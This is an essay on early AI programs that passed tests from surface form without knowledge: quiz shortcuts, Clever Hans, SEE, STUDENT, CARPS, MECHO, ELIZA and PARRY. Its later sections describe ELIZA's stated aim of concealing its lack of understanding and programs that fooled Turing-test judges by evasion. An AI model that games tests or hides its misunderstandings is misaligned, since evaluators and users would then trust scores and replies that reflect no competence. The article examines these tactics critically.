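# The Ignorance Principle in early AI: answering test questions by surface form instead of knowledge

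## Answering from the form of a question: the idea and its name

The Ignorance Principle is the practice of solving a task from the form of its questions, without using knowledge of the subject. Several well-known artificial intelligence programs of the 1960s worked this way, including STUDENT (1964), which solved school algebra problems with almost no information about what the words meant. The phrase is a descriptive label with no known originator. It contrasts with the Knowledge Principle, Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. The practice still matters because people judge machines largely by tests, and a score does not reveal how a machine arrived at its answers.

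### A quiz and a rule that passes it

The quiz below has three questions, each in two versions. The right options are in italics.

| Question | First version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| What is a luthier? | (a) a small boat; (b) *a person who makes or repairs stringed instruments*; (c) a tax | (a) a flat-bottomed boat for carrying grain on canals; (b) *a guitar or violin maker*; (c) a tax that landowners once paid on their windows |
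| Why does bread dough rise? | (a) *yeast feeds on sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps*; (b) the salt swells; (c) the flour melts | (a) *yeast gives off gas*; (b) the salt crystals take up water and swell to several times their size; (c) the flour melts in the warmth of the kitchen |
| What is an isthmus? | (a) a deep lake; (b) a cold wind; (c) *a narrow strip of land, with water on both sides, that joins two larger areas* | (a) a deep lake that a retreating glacier left behind; (b) a cold wind that blows off the mountains in spring; (c) *a narrow land bridge* |

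A program that always chooses the longest option gets all three questions right on the first version, without needing to see the questions. Blind guessing would do that only once in 27 attempts, so the score looks like evidence of some learning. The same program gets nothing right on the reworded version, though a person who knows what a luthier is hardly notices the change.

Choosing the longest option works because a test writer who wants the right option to be beyond dispute adds qualifications to it. Wrong options, which test designers call distractors, don't need them. Length is therefore a *surface cue*, a feature of a question's wording, format or answer options that points to the right answer without domain knowledge. *Domain knowledge* means facts and methods about the subject, here yeast and coastlines, as opposed to facts about how people write quizzes. "Choose the longest" is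 a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on a test but fails once someone changes or removes the surface cues. A competence is *brittle* if it fails after changes that a person with the same score would hardly notice.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. It depends on the test-taker as well as the test. The first version of the quiz might measure general knowledge fairly well in a class of ten-year-olds who have never thought about option length, but it doesn't measure general knowledge in the program.

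Rewording can also distinguish a shortcut from blind guessing. Someone who guesses on the reworded quiz should get about a third of the answers right. Three questions are too few to show the difference, because a guesser scores zero on them about 30% of the time. On thirty such questions, a guesser would score zero about once in 190,000 attempts, so a zero would be strong evidence that the test-taker was following a rule that gives wrong answers after the rewording.

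### Clever Hans

The classic case of detecting a shortcut involved a horse, about sixty years before STUDENT. In Berlin in 1904, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that appeared to do arithmetic, read, spell, tell the date and analyse musical chords, mostly by tapping out numbers with a forefoot. Fraud was the obvious suspicion, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched Hans, found no tricks and recommended further study.

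The psychologist Carl Stumpf led that study in the autumn, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments. Pfungst (1911) explains the simple basic design in *Clever Hans*. Hans got some problems from a questioner who knew the answer and others when nobody present knew it. A horse that could think would do equally well on both. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or a bad day.

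| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. The results were less clear when Hans was asked for the weekdays of various dates. He got 4 of 14 right with a questioner who did not know the answers, a fairly good score, but the horse's keeper was present and knew the weekdays for those four dates. When Pfungst moved to more remote dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost".

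So Hans was getting something from the people around him. To find out what, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. The other 11 trials were doubtful because Hans strained so hard to get a look. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had left 39 of 108 trials doubtful, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Hans seemed to need no visual signal at all because the small blinders blocked his view only some of the time and von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which the horse could not see.

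Von Osten's theory was that Hans heard the questioner's silent inner speech, and his tests supported it. As he had predicted, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when the supposed sound was blocked and all 28 right when it was not. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers even with the sound supposedly blocked, and equally good ones when he did not ask the question even in his head. Von Osten's expectations had evidently shaped his results.

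The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then tested the cue directly. A questioner who suppressed the movement got wrong answers, and one who made it deliberately could get any number he liked. The deliberate test is easy to leave out, but it is important because a drop in score when a cue is removed shows only that the subject needed something that went with the cue. Producing the answers with the cue alone shows that the cue was enough.

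Hans's original performances were still genuine, and under ordinary conditions he answered nearly every question correctly. He had a remarkable ability to detect movements that professional animal trainers had missed, and he used it in place of arithmetic.

### Reasons for leaving knowledge out

Unlike von Osten, who did not know that his horse was using a shortcut, the AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s knew that their programs contained very little knowledge, and they had decent reasons for building them that way.

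One reason was that computers at the time had no room for a large store of everyday facts. David Parnas, a student at Carnegie Mellon in those years, recalls in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM) that computers then did mainly numerical work, and that a program which played chess badly but by the rules counted as an accomplishment.

Researchers also hoped that they would not need one. In a 1961 survey of the field, Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, divided its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, which are all kinds of method not tied to any subject. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, later described the hope of those years as finding "a few simple but very powerful techniques" that together would produce intelligent programs. The choice of problems made this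 hope easier to sustain. According to *Searching in a Maze, in Search of Knowledge*, the favourite cases were cryptarithmetic (sums with letters in place of digits), board games, and proofs in logic and geometry, which served early AI much as the fruit fly served genetics. The rules of checkers, for example, fit on a page and fully determine which moves are legal, so a program with no general knowledge is at little disadvantage.

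Researchers were also curious about how much a program could do with very little. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built a small box that played penny matching, a game in which one player tries to show the same side of a coin as the other. It consistently beat Parnas and his colleagues, who thought it was very intelligent. The box only stored its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could beat it.

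A program like this has some value as an experiment. If it succeeds at a task without a certain kind of knowledge, then the task, as posed, did not require that knowledge. It is a mistake, though, to conclude from the program's success that it must have the knowledge.

### Guzman's SEE

The fairest contemporary judgement on such programs concerns one that worked on pictures. Adolfo Guzman's SEE (1968), written at MIT, took a line drawing of a pile of blocks and worked out which regions of the drawing belonged to the same block. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, go through its method. Low-level routines find the regions, edges and corners in the drawing. SEE then classifies the corners by shape and treats each shape as evidence:

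- An "arrow", three lines meeting like an arrowhead on its shaft, usually comes from an outside corner of one object. SEE links the two regions on either side of the shaft.
- A "fork", three lines meeting like a Y, usually comes from three faces of one object. SEE links all three regions.
- A "T" usually appears where the edge of one object disappears behind another. It counts against a link, and in certain configurations it cancels one that a neighbouring corner would have produced.

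SEE treats regions joined by these links as one object. If only one link joins two groups whose regions are otherwise strongly linked, SEE deletes it. In one drawing of a three-block bridge with a fourth block lying across it, the program correctly sorted thirteen regions into four objects, although it had no representation of what a brick or a wedge normally looks like.

These cues are much better than option length. Test writers tend to make right answers longer, but an editor can quickly fix that. Arrows and forks result from how solid objects project onto a flat picture, so they work in a great many scenes, though not all. A concave corner can produce a fork whose three regions don't belong together, and T-shaped corners can line up by coincidence and suggest a connection that isn't there.

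Whether local evidence of form is enough depends on the property in question, and sometimes one can prove that it is or isn't. Suppose someone repeatedly examines a picture through a tiny round window and keeps no record of where the window was. The collected views are enough to establish whether the picture consists entirely of separate solid rectangles, because every view of such a picture must show a uniform patch, a straight edge or a right-angled corner, and a single exception rules it out. They are not enough to establish whether the figure is all in one piece. A connected figure and a disconnected one can yield exactly the same collection of views, and Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that statistics about such views cannot in general separate the two cases. Finding the objects in a scene is a problem of the second type, since it means deciding what is connected to what. The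 theorem does not apply directly to SEE, which keeps track of which regions meet at which corner. But the version of SEE with cancellation, which is less local because it takes neighbouring corners into account, made fewer mistakes, which fits this pattern.

Minsky and Papert list three faults in SEE. It makes ordinary mistakes, such as treating a figure as one body when people would see several. It is inflexible, because it cannot offer a second analysis if another program rejects its first. The third fault is what they call "ignorance", the inability to use knowledge about common or plausible shapes. They call it "a virtue to be able to go so far" without outside information, but "a fault to insist on this". Their colleague Patrick Winston acted on much the same view. His 1970 program used SEE as a component and added descriptions of support and of structures such as arches, which it could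 learn from examples.

### Power and knowledge

The same report describes the disagreement in general terms, using the example of automatic theorem proving. A program receives a set of statements, such as axioms of algebra or facts about pencils on desks and desks in houses, and must prove or disprove others. The programs worked reasonably well with few statements and easy problems. As the problems grew, the number of possible deductions grew exponentially and the programs slowed to a stop.

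Minsky and Papert distinguish two ways to respond. The *power* strategy is to increase computing ability in general, through faster or more parallel machines, better search or stronger rules of deduction. The improvement is meant to be "uniform", meaning independent of the particular facts in the database. The *knowledge* strategy is to find better ways to express, recognize and use many particular kinds of knowledge. On this view, a scientist solves a new problem mainly by drawing on well-organized, relevant facts, models, analogies and plans. A very intelligent person might have much the same general thinking processes as a child but differ in what they know about organizing knowledge.

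They favoured knowledge, but called the contrast a caricature and said that nobody held either position in its extreme form. The power strategy differs somewhat from the Ignorance Principle, because a theorem prover makes valid deductions, though far too many of them, rather than exploiting the wording of its problems. Both a theorem prover and a program like SEE are attempts to get by without much knowledge of the particular subject.

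By the early 1970s that hope was fading at MIT. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* promised the US defence research agency "packaged collections of knowledge about many different kinds of things", and within a few years Goldstein and Papert described the shift from power to knowledge as complete. They attributed the shift to a decade of experience in which uniform methods had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems. Adding facts was not enough by itself, however. The theorem provers that Minsky and Papert criticized could not prove advanced theorems with too little knowledge, but giving them too much made them fail on easy questions.

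## STUDENT: algebra word problems without knowing what the words mean

STUDENT could work with very few facts because a school algebra problem usually contains nearly everything needed to answer it. Daniel Bobrow wrote the program at MIT for his doctoral thesis under Minsky. In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964), Bobrow explains that he chose algebra because equations are a convenient way to store information, methods for solving them already existed, and first-year high-school textbooks were full of problems in fairly simple English.

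In his thesis, Bobrow describes STUDENT as understanding English, but in a narrow sense. He defines a computer as understanding a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions using the information in them. A program that gets the right answers meets this definition however it gets them, so one has to look at how STUDENT worked to tell whether it had any grasp of what its words meant.

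### From sentences to equations

In one of the thesis's examples, Tom runs 45 advertisements. His customers number twice the square of 20 per cent of that figure, and the problem asks how many there are. The original wording is a single long sentence beginning with "if". STUDENT deals with it as follows:

1. It replaces certain phrases with standard ones. "Twice" becomes "2 times", "per cent" becomes "percent", and "square of" becomes "square".
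2. It looks up each word in a dictionary and tags the ones that help to build equations. "Times", "square", "percent" and "of" are operators, "gets" is a verb, "he" is a pronoun and "what" is a question word. "Customers" and "advertisements" get no tag at all.
3. It splits the text into simple sentences. If the text has the form "if", some words, a comma, a question word and some more words, the part after "if" becomes a statement and the rest becomes a question. A comma followed by "and" marks another split. Tom's problem comes out as two statements and a question.
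4. It reads "is" as "equals", so the phrase on the left of "is" equals the phrase on the right.
5. It searches each phrase for operators, in a fixed order of precedence, and rewrites the phrase around them. "Percent" divides the number before it by 100. "Of" means multiplication if a number comes directly before it, and otherwise it is just another word.
6. The words left over, apart from "a", "an" and "the", become the name of an unknown quantity.

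The result is three equations:

- number of customers Tom gets = 2 × (0.2 × number of advertisements he runs)²
- number of advertisements he runs = 45
- X00001 = number of customers Tom gets

X00001 is a label that the program makes up for the quantity it has to find. The answer is 162.

STUDENT does not need to know what a customer is to do any of this. Another rule handles sentences with a subject, a verb, a number and a unit. Bobrow's example is that the witches of Firth brew 3 magic potions, which STUDENT turns into a statement that the number of magic potions the witches of Firth brew is 3. It would do the same for guppies or a made-up word. An advantage of leaving meaning out is that the program needs no entry for most of the many things textbook authors write about.

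The disadvantage is that STUDENT identifies an unknown only by its exact wording, so at first it treats any two phrases that differ at all as different quantities.

### When the equations are not enough

Suppose a car gets 15 miles per gallon, Boston is 250 miles from New York, and the question is how many gallons of gas the trip takes. The sentences give values for the car's gas consumption and the distance, but no equation connects either of them to the number of gallons. When STUDENT fails to solve the set of equations, it searches its store of general facts.

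A companion program called REMEMBER fills this store. It accepts facts in seven fixed sentence forms, such as "distance equals speed times time", "feet is the plural of foot", "Bill is a person" and "one half always means 0.5". Only the first of these forms states a relation between quantities. The others specify how the program handles words. For instance, "Bill is a person" only attaches the tag "person" to "Bill".

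STUDENT files each stored equation under the first word of each quantity in it, ignoring "number of". For the gas problem, it retrieves two equations about distance. One involves speed and time and doesn't help solve the problem. The other sets distance equal to gas consumption times the number of gallons of gas used.

The program still has to connect the stored word "distance" with the problem's "distance between Boston and New York". It assumes that two different phrases name the same thing if they are identical except that one has a pronoun where the other has a noun phrase. It also assumes this if the later phrase appears intact inside the earlier one, on the theory that writers often shorten a phrase after using it once. STUDENT prints each such assumption for the user. In this case the assumptions are right and the answer is 16.66 gallons.

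If the equations still have no solution, the program applies optional rewordings. For example, it can replace "the perimeter of the rectangle" with twice the sum of the rectangle's length and width, and then start again. If this also fails, it prompts the user for help. In one problem, a ship's gross weight is 20,000 tons, its net weight is 15,000 tons, and the task is to find the weight of the cargo. STUDENT lists its unknowns and prompts the user for any other relationships among them. The user types that the cargo's weight is the difference between the gross weight and the net weight, and STUDENT gives the answer as 5,000 tons.

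In this exchange, the user supplied the one fact about ships that the problem tested. Bobrow counts the exchange as a strength, and it was one compared with programs that simply stopped. STUDENT looks for more information only when it can't solve its equations. If a misreading produces equations that have a solution, the program prints the solution and stops.

### Bill, his father and his father's uncle

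Age problems needed extra rules because they hardly ever name the quantities involved. "Bill's father is twice as old as Bill," for example, compares Bill's father's age with Bill's age without mentioning either. In the thesis's main example, the uncle of Bill's father is twice as old as Bill's father, who in two years will be three times as old as Bill. The three ages add up to 92, and the task is to find Bill's age.

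STUDENT recognizes an age problem by the phrases "as old as", "years old" and "age". These phrases only trigger its extra rules for age problems. STUDENT doesn't connect them with time or growing up.

Next it adds "'s age" to every person word that doesn't already have a possessive ending, so "Bill's father's uncle" becomes "Bill's father's uncle's age". Someone must already have labeled "Bill", "father" and "uncle" as person words for the program. It has no other information about families, such as that a father is a parent, that he must be older than his child, or that an uncle is a relative.

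STUDENT then deletes the now redundant "as old as" and "years old", and changes "will be" to "is", since "2 years from now" already indicates the future. When a phrase like that opens a sentence, STUDENT applies it to every age in the sentence that doesn't have its own time phrase, treating "in 2 years" as "add 2". It therefore correctly adds two years to both Bill's age and his father's, although it contains no information about people aging at the same rate.

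STUDENT replaces "their ages" with a list of every age mentioned anywhere in the problem, without identifying who "they" are. If an earlier sentence had mentioned a neighbour's age, STUDENT would have added that age to the sum.

With U for the uncle's age, F for the father's and B for Bill's, the three sentences come out like this:

| Sentence in the problem | After the age rules | Equation |
|---|---|---|
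| Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father | Bill's father's uncle's age is 2 times Bill's father's age | U = 2F |
| 2 years from now Bill's father will be 3 times as old as Bill | Bill's father's age plus 2 is 3 times the sum of Bill's age and 2 | F + 2 = 3(B + 2) |
| The sum of their ages is 92 | The total of the uncle's age, the father's age and Bill's age is 92 | U + F + B = 92 |

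The second equation simplifies to F = 3B + 4. Substituting 2F for U in the third gives 3F + B = 92, and substituting 3B + 4 for F gives 10B + 12 = 92. So Bill is 8, his father is 28 and the uncle is 56. In two years the father will be 30 and Bill will be 10, as the problem requires.

If we change "father" to "son" throughout and tell the program that "son" is a person word, the equations stay the same apart from the names. STUDENT would report that Bill is 8 even though his son is 28, an answer that anyone who knows what a son is would reject.

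STUDENT's rules are still much better than "choose the longest option". The text of an algebra problem contains the information that determines the answer, and once the equations are right, the program solves them by valid steps. Its shortcuts are in how it reads the problem, and they depend on textbook writers' habits, such as using "is" for equality and leaving out the word "age".

Some of the shortcuts also help people. In another problem from the thesis, Mary is 24. She is twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now. STUDENT replaces "was when" with "was K years ago", where K is a new unknown, and starts a new sentence with "K years ago". It took less than a minute to find that Ann is 18. Bobrow reports that a graduate student needed over five minutes, but could set up the equations much faster after learning the trick.

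### Misreadings and limits

The rules go wrong when an ordinary phrase happens to look like algebra. Bobrow gives several examples:

- "The number of times I went to the movies" should be one quantity. Because "times" is always an operator, STUDENT multiplies an unknown called "number of" by an unknown called "I went to the movies".
- "2 of the boys who passed" becomes 2 multiplied by "the boys who passed", because "of" follows a number.
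- If Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears, the comma before "and" splits the sentence. One half says that Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas. The other half is just "4 pears".

The second error is easy to fix by treating "of" as multiplication only after a number smaller than 1, as in "0.5 of the profit". The error with apples and pears is harder to fix because the program would need a more sophisticated grammar to tell a list from two joined statements.

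STUDENT also cannot recognize a paraphrase on its own. The thesis mentions "successful candidates" and "students who passed the admissions test", which could easily refer to the same people in a problem about a school. Bobrow explains that STUDENT would never connect the two phrases because it has no knowledge of the real world and "its value system for success". A user can add a rule that one phrase sometimes means the other, but somebody has to foresee the need for it.

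Some of the limits were mathematical. STUDENT couldn't solve quadratic equations, and it could use a stored fact such as "distance equals speed times time" only once in a problem, so it couldn't handle two journeys at different speeds. It also couldn't solve the classic puzzle of how long two spigots take to fill a tub together when one alone would take an hour and the other two hours. The size of the tub cancels out of the calculation, but the solver didn't attempt equations with so many unknowns. The program already filled almost all the available memory.

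STUDENT couldn't solve most textbook problems exactly as written, but Bobrow could usually find a paraphrase that it would accept. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate a technique, but it makes the list of solved problems a poor measure of the program's ability to read, because someone who understood both the problem and the wordings the program could handle had often rewritten the problem first.

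In *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems* (1968), Eugene Charniak, another MIT student, exposed the phrase-matching rule by changing the question in the gas problem. The problem still gives the distance between Boston and New York as 250 miles, but it now asks how much gas a trip between Paris and Peking would take. STUDENT would still answer 16.66 gallons, because its stored fact mentions a "distance" and the program matches this to the only phrase in the problem that begins with that word. The original question had made this look like a sensible inference about a journey. The same rule could equate "street" with "street light", but it would not connect "the volume of the pile" with "the pile's volume".

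### People and impossible problems

People may not always do better. In *Cognitive Processes in Solving Algebra Word Problems* (1966), Jeffery Paige and Herbert Simon took STUDENT's direct translation of words into equations as a first model of a human solver and compared it with what people did. Some of their problems described situations that could not exist.

In the best known of these, someone saws a board into two pieces. One piece is two-thirds as long as the whole board, and the other is four feet longer than the first. If the board is x feet long, the pieces are 2x/3 and 2x/3 + 4, so x = 4x/3 + 4, which gives the board a length of −12 feet.

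STUDENT would need help to get this far, because the problem never states that the lengths of the two pieces add up to the length of the board. If a user typed that fact in a form the program accepted, the equations would have a solution. Bobrow's thesis describes no check on whether an answer is physically possible, so nothing would stop the program from printing −12.

Some of the people did essentially the same thing, translating the sentences faithfully into equations that give a negative length without seeing anything wrong. Others noticed that a piece longer than two-thirds of the board can't fit alongside a piece that is already two-thirds of it. Still others changed the problem without realizing it, and wrote equations in which the two-thirds piece was the longer one. Those equations give a board of 12 feet, which is a possible length but doesn't fit the problem as written. People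 who drew a single diagram containing all the information tended to be the ones who saw the contradiction.

The people who changed the problem translated it less accurately than STUDENT would have, because their knowledge of boards overrode the words. The people who translated it faithfully show that the Ignorance Principle also describes how some people do algebra. On an ordinary textbook problem, all these people might have got the same right answer, leaving an examiner no way to tell them apart. Researchers later gave altered word problems to language models for much the same reason.

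### Meaning or tricks

Minsky described STUDENT in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. In 1968 he called it a prime example of "the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems", a remark quoted at the start of *STUDENT*, a chapter of the textbook *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming*. But in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he wrote that STUDENT "used a lot of tricks". It treated "is" as usually meaning "equals". It also treated "age" and "old" as standing for numbers, but had no information connecting them with time. With a couple of hundred such facts about words, it sometimes got the right answer.

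The two descriptions are compatible if "meaning" in 1968 referred to the equations. STUDENT could ignore most of English grammar because it was looking only for relations between quantities. The thesis itself argues that knowing the context in advance makes a sentence far simpler to analyze. In that sense the program did use the meaning of algebra, though it had almost no information about the meaning of "father".

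(One detail in the later account doesn't match the thesis. Minsky writes that STUDENT noticed a resemblance between "Bill's father's uncle" and "Bill's father". In the worked problem the program doesn't use any resemblance. It keeps the two ages apart simply because their names contain different words.)

Minsky asks whether STUDENT used tricks to avoid the real meanings, or whether what people call meanings "really are just clever bags of tricks". He didn't intend "tricks" as a dismissal. His example is the number three. A person can recognize three things by counting them aloud, matching them one to one with a standard set of three, or seeing a familiar grouping. None of these methods is the true meaning of "three" or very powerful alone. A person understands the number by having all of them and being able to switch when one fails.

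If meanings are bags of tricks, the fact that STUDENT's rules can be listed is no objection to it, since a person's could in principle be listed too. But STUDENT had too few tricks for each word and too few connections between them. Minsky similarly says that a computer with only a single way of dealing with numbers could not understand what a number is. STUDENT had only one way of reading "times". It could try optional rewordings or ask for help, but it did so only when it couldn't solve the equations. A person also tries another reading when an answer is absurd. Noticing that takes some knowledge of what boards and sons are like, which STUDENT didn't have.

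The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was far less willing to credit STUDENT with any understanding. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he used Bobrow's own example about going to the movies to argue against Minsky's enthusiastic account of the program, and he rejected the idea that success in a narrow domain is a first step towards handling ordinary language. Bobrow had called STUDENT "a first step toward natural language communication with computers" and expected that a larger machine using the same techniques could converse usefully within a limited subject.

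Dreyfus had the stronger argument about what the program understood, since a system that multiplies by "I went to the movies" is not reading the sentence. His point about first steps is harder to assess. STUDENT's rules worked because the program could assume that every text was an algebra problem, and this assumption doesn't help with a newspaper. But Bobrow limited his claim about larger machines to a narrow range of material, and the movies example shows only that the existing rules were too crude. Other researchers could find out by trying how much more a program would need, even for a related school subject.

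### What CARPS and MECHO had to add

Charniak's CARPS (1968) was written for freshman calculus problems that ask how fast some quantity is changing. It kept STUDENT's general plan of tagging words and splitting sentences. But STUDENT turned nearly every simple sentence into exactly one equation, and it had no other way to store information. Charniak points out that this fails for a sentence like "A ship is traveling east," which contains information the solver needs but no equation.

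CARPS therefore builds a "structure" for each object, a tree that collects all the information in the text about it. In one problem, a ship is 30 miles south of a point and travelling west at 25 miles per hour, and the question is how fast its distance from the point is increasing. The ship's structure holds its position, direction and speed. The program uses these to form an equation for the distance after T hours, the square root of 900 + 625T², and differentiates it. The answer is zero because the ship is initially moving at right angles to the line joining it to the point. CARPS took 41 seconds to solve the problem.

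In another problem, a 20-foot ladder leans against a house, with its foot 12 feet from the wall and sliding away at 2 feet per second. The solver must find how fast the top is moving. This requires knowing that the ladder, wall and ground form a right triangle, which the problem doesn't mention. In CARPS, the word "ladder" signals that the program may need certain extra equations. This is limited domain knowledge, since a single word triggers it and the program covers only problems about distances and volumes. Charniak still regarded understanding unrestricted English as out of reach.

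MECHO, which Alan Bundy and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh described in *Solving Mechanics Problems Using Meta-Level Inference* (1979), had to add more knowledge. One of its problems asks how fast a man of 12 stone accelerates when a light rope over a pulley connects him to a weight of 10 stone. A physicist treats the man as a point with mass and takes "light" to mean that the rope's mass can be ignored. MECHO had stored descriptions of standard arrangements such as pulley systems, which supplied the missing facts that the tension is the same on both sides of the pulley and that one load rises as fast as the other falls. A program that only translated the sentences would have had no equation connecting the two weights. MECHO also needed a strategy for choosing among the laws of mechanics. It started with an equation containing the quantity it had to find, then looked for further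 equations to deal with any new unknowns, such as the tension. In this problem, the man accelerates downwards at one-eleventh of the acceleration due to gravity.

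## ELIZA: a conversation arranged so that ignorance does not show

When a program misreads an algebra problem, somebody can check its answer, but most remarks in a conversation are neither right nor wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum used this difference in ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations in ordinary English. ELIZA had even less information about the world than STUDENT, yet some users were hard to convince that they were not talking to a person.

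### One sentence, step by step

In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum compares the program to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same form of reply works whatever follows "I am".

ELIZA takes its rules from a separate file called a script, which lists keywords. Each keyword has one or more templates for splitting up a sentence, and each template has a list of patterns for building a reply from the pieces. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA deals with it like this:

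1. It looks up each word from left to right. "Well" is not a keyword. At the comma the program has still found no keyword, so it deletes everything up to that point. If it had found one, it would have deleted everything after the comma instead.
2. "My" is a keyword. The program changes it to "your" and changes "me" to "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. The first template for "my" requires "your" and, somewhere after it, a word with the tag "family", such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" doesn't have this tag, so the template fails.
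4. The next template requires only "your". It matches, and "boyfriend made you come here" becomes the piece after "your".
5. The first reply pattern for this template is "your" followed by that piece. ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here".

If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank usually determines the reply. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people often use the word with somebody specific in mind, so ELIZA can ask who that is. He acknowledged that rules like this one rest on hypotheses about the world, so the script does contain some knowledge.

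ELIZA also uses the reply patterns for each template in turn. "Men are all alike" produces "In what way". Later in the conversation, "You are like my father in some ways" leads to the same list, and the program prints the next reply, "What resemblance do you see".

The most impressive reply comes near the end of the conversation, when the user types the single word "Bullies" and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. When "my" is the top keyword, ELIZA builds an extra reply and puts it in a queue. "Bullies" is not a keyword, so the program printed the oldest reply in the queue, which can make it seem that the therapist has been wondering about the boyfriend all along. At other times when it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on".

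### Why a therapist

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. DOCTOR imitates a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who draws patients out largely by reflecting their statements back to them, which a program can roughly do by swapping pronouns.

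The psychotherapy setting also lets ELIZA avoid answering questions. The script responds to "what", "how" and "when" with replies such as "Why do you ask". A patient might take this for a therapist's technique, whereas someone asking a railway clerk about the next train would think something was wrong.

STUDENT printed its assumptions and asked for help when it could not solve its equations. Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives, by contrast, had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding". He regarded this as a limitation, because a program that hides its misunderstandings gives people no reason to correct them. For him, the crucial test of understanding was whether one could draw valid conclusions from what one was told, not whether one could keep a conversation going. His example is a man who says he is not married and later speaks of his wife. ELIZA would miss the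 contradiction, since it discards nearly everything the user types. It might well reply "Tell me more about your family", because "wife" is tagged as a family word.

Users did not need ELIZA to pass that test. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) reports that Weizenbaum's secretary insisted on being left alone with the program, and that some practising psychiatrists thought it could become an almost automatic form of psychotherapy.

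### Chatbot or experiment

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. Some of the evidence comes from a short article that Weizenbaum published in 1962, before ELIZA, about a program for the board game gomoku. The article was titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent". In it he wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool observers, and that one could measure success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

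The title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. The paper also proposes experiments, such as making the program gradually worse to find out when people stop believing in it. An unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's archive at MIT describes plans for further work on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

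Weizenbaum never ran these experiments, although researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard did use ELIZA to study two-person communication. Meanwhile, copies of the program circulated without the research plan, so most people encountered ELIZA only as a simulated therapist. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby company, wrote a version that spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and in 1977 a magazine printed one short enough for hobbyists to type in.

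Shrager makes a good case that Weizenbaum was more interested in the users than in the program. The claim that Weizenbaum did not intend a chatbot at all is harder to accept, because his 1966 paper also describes a future, improved ELIZA that would learn from the people it talked to and become a useful conversational partner.

### The Turing test and how to evade it

Weizenbaum called people's refusal to believe that ELIZA was a machine "a striking form of Turing's test". Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Since the interrogator may ask about anything, the test should quickly expose a program without knowledge, but only if the interrogator asks revealing questions in the time available and counts poor answers against the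 program. A program can avoid this penalty by playing a character who has an excuse for poor answers.

PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, notes that paranoid patients are often unresponsive and change the subject, so the program's failures were consistent with its role. Weizenbaum parodied the result by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

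Shieber was a referee at the first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston in 1991. The organizers knew that no program could pass an open test, so they restricted each conversation to one topic and told judges not to use "trickery or guile". Equipment trouble then cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. It used ELIZA's methods, often repeating a judge's words with the pronouns swapped, sometimes wrongly. Weintraub cleverly chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so a judge could take nonsense for whimsy. When Shieber asked how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and then repeating a question several times, both of which would have broken the rules.

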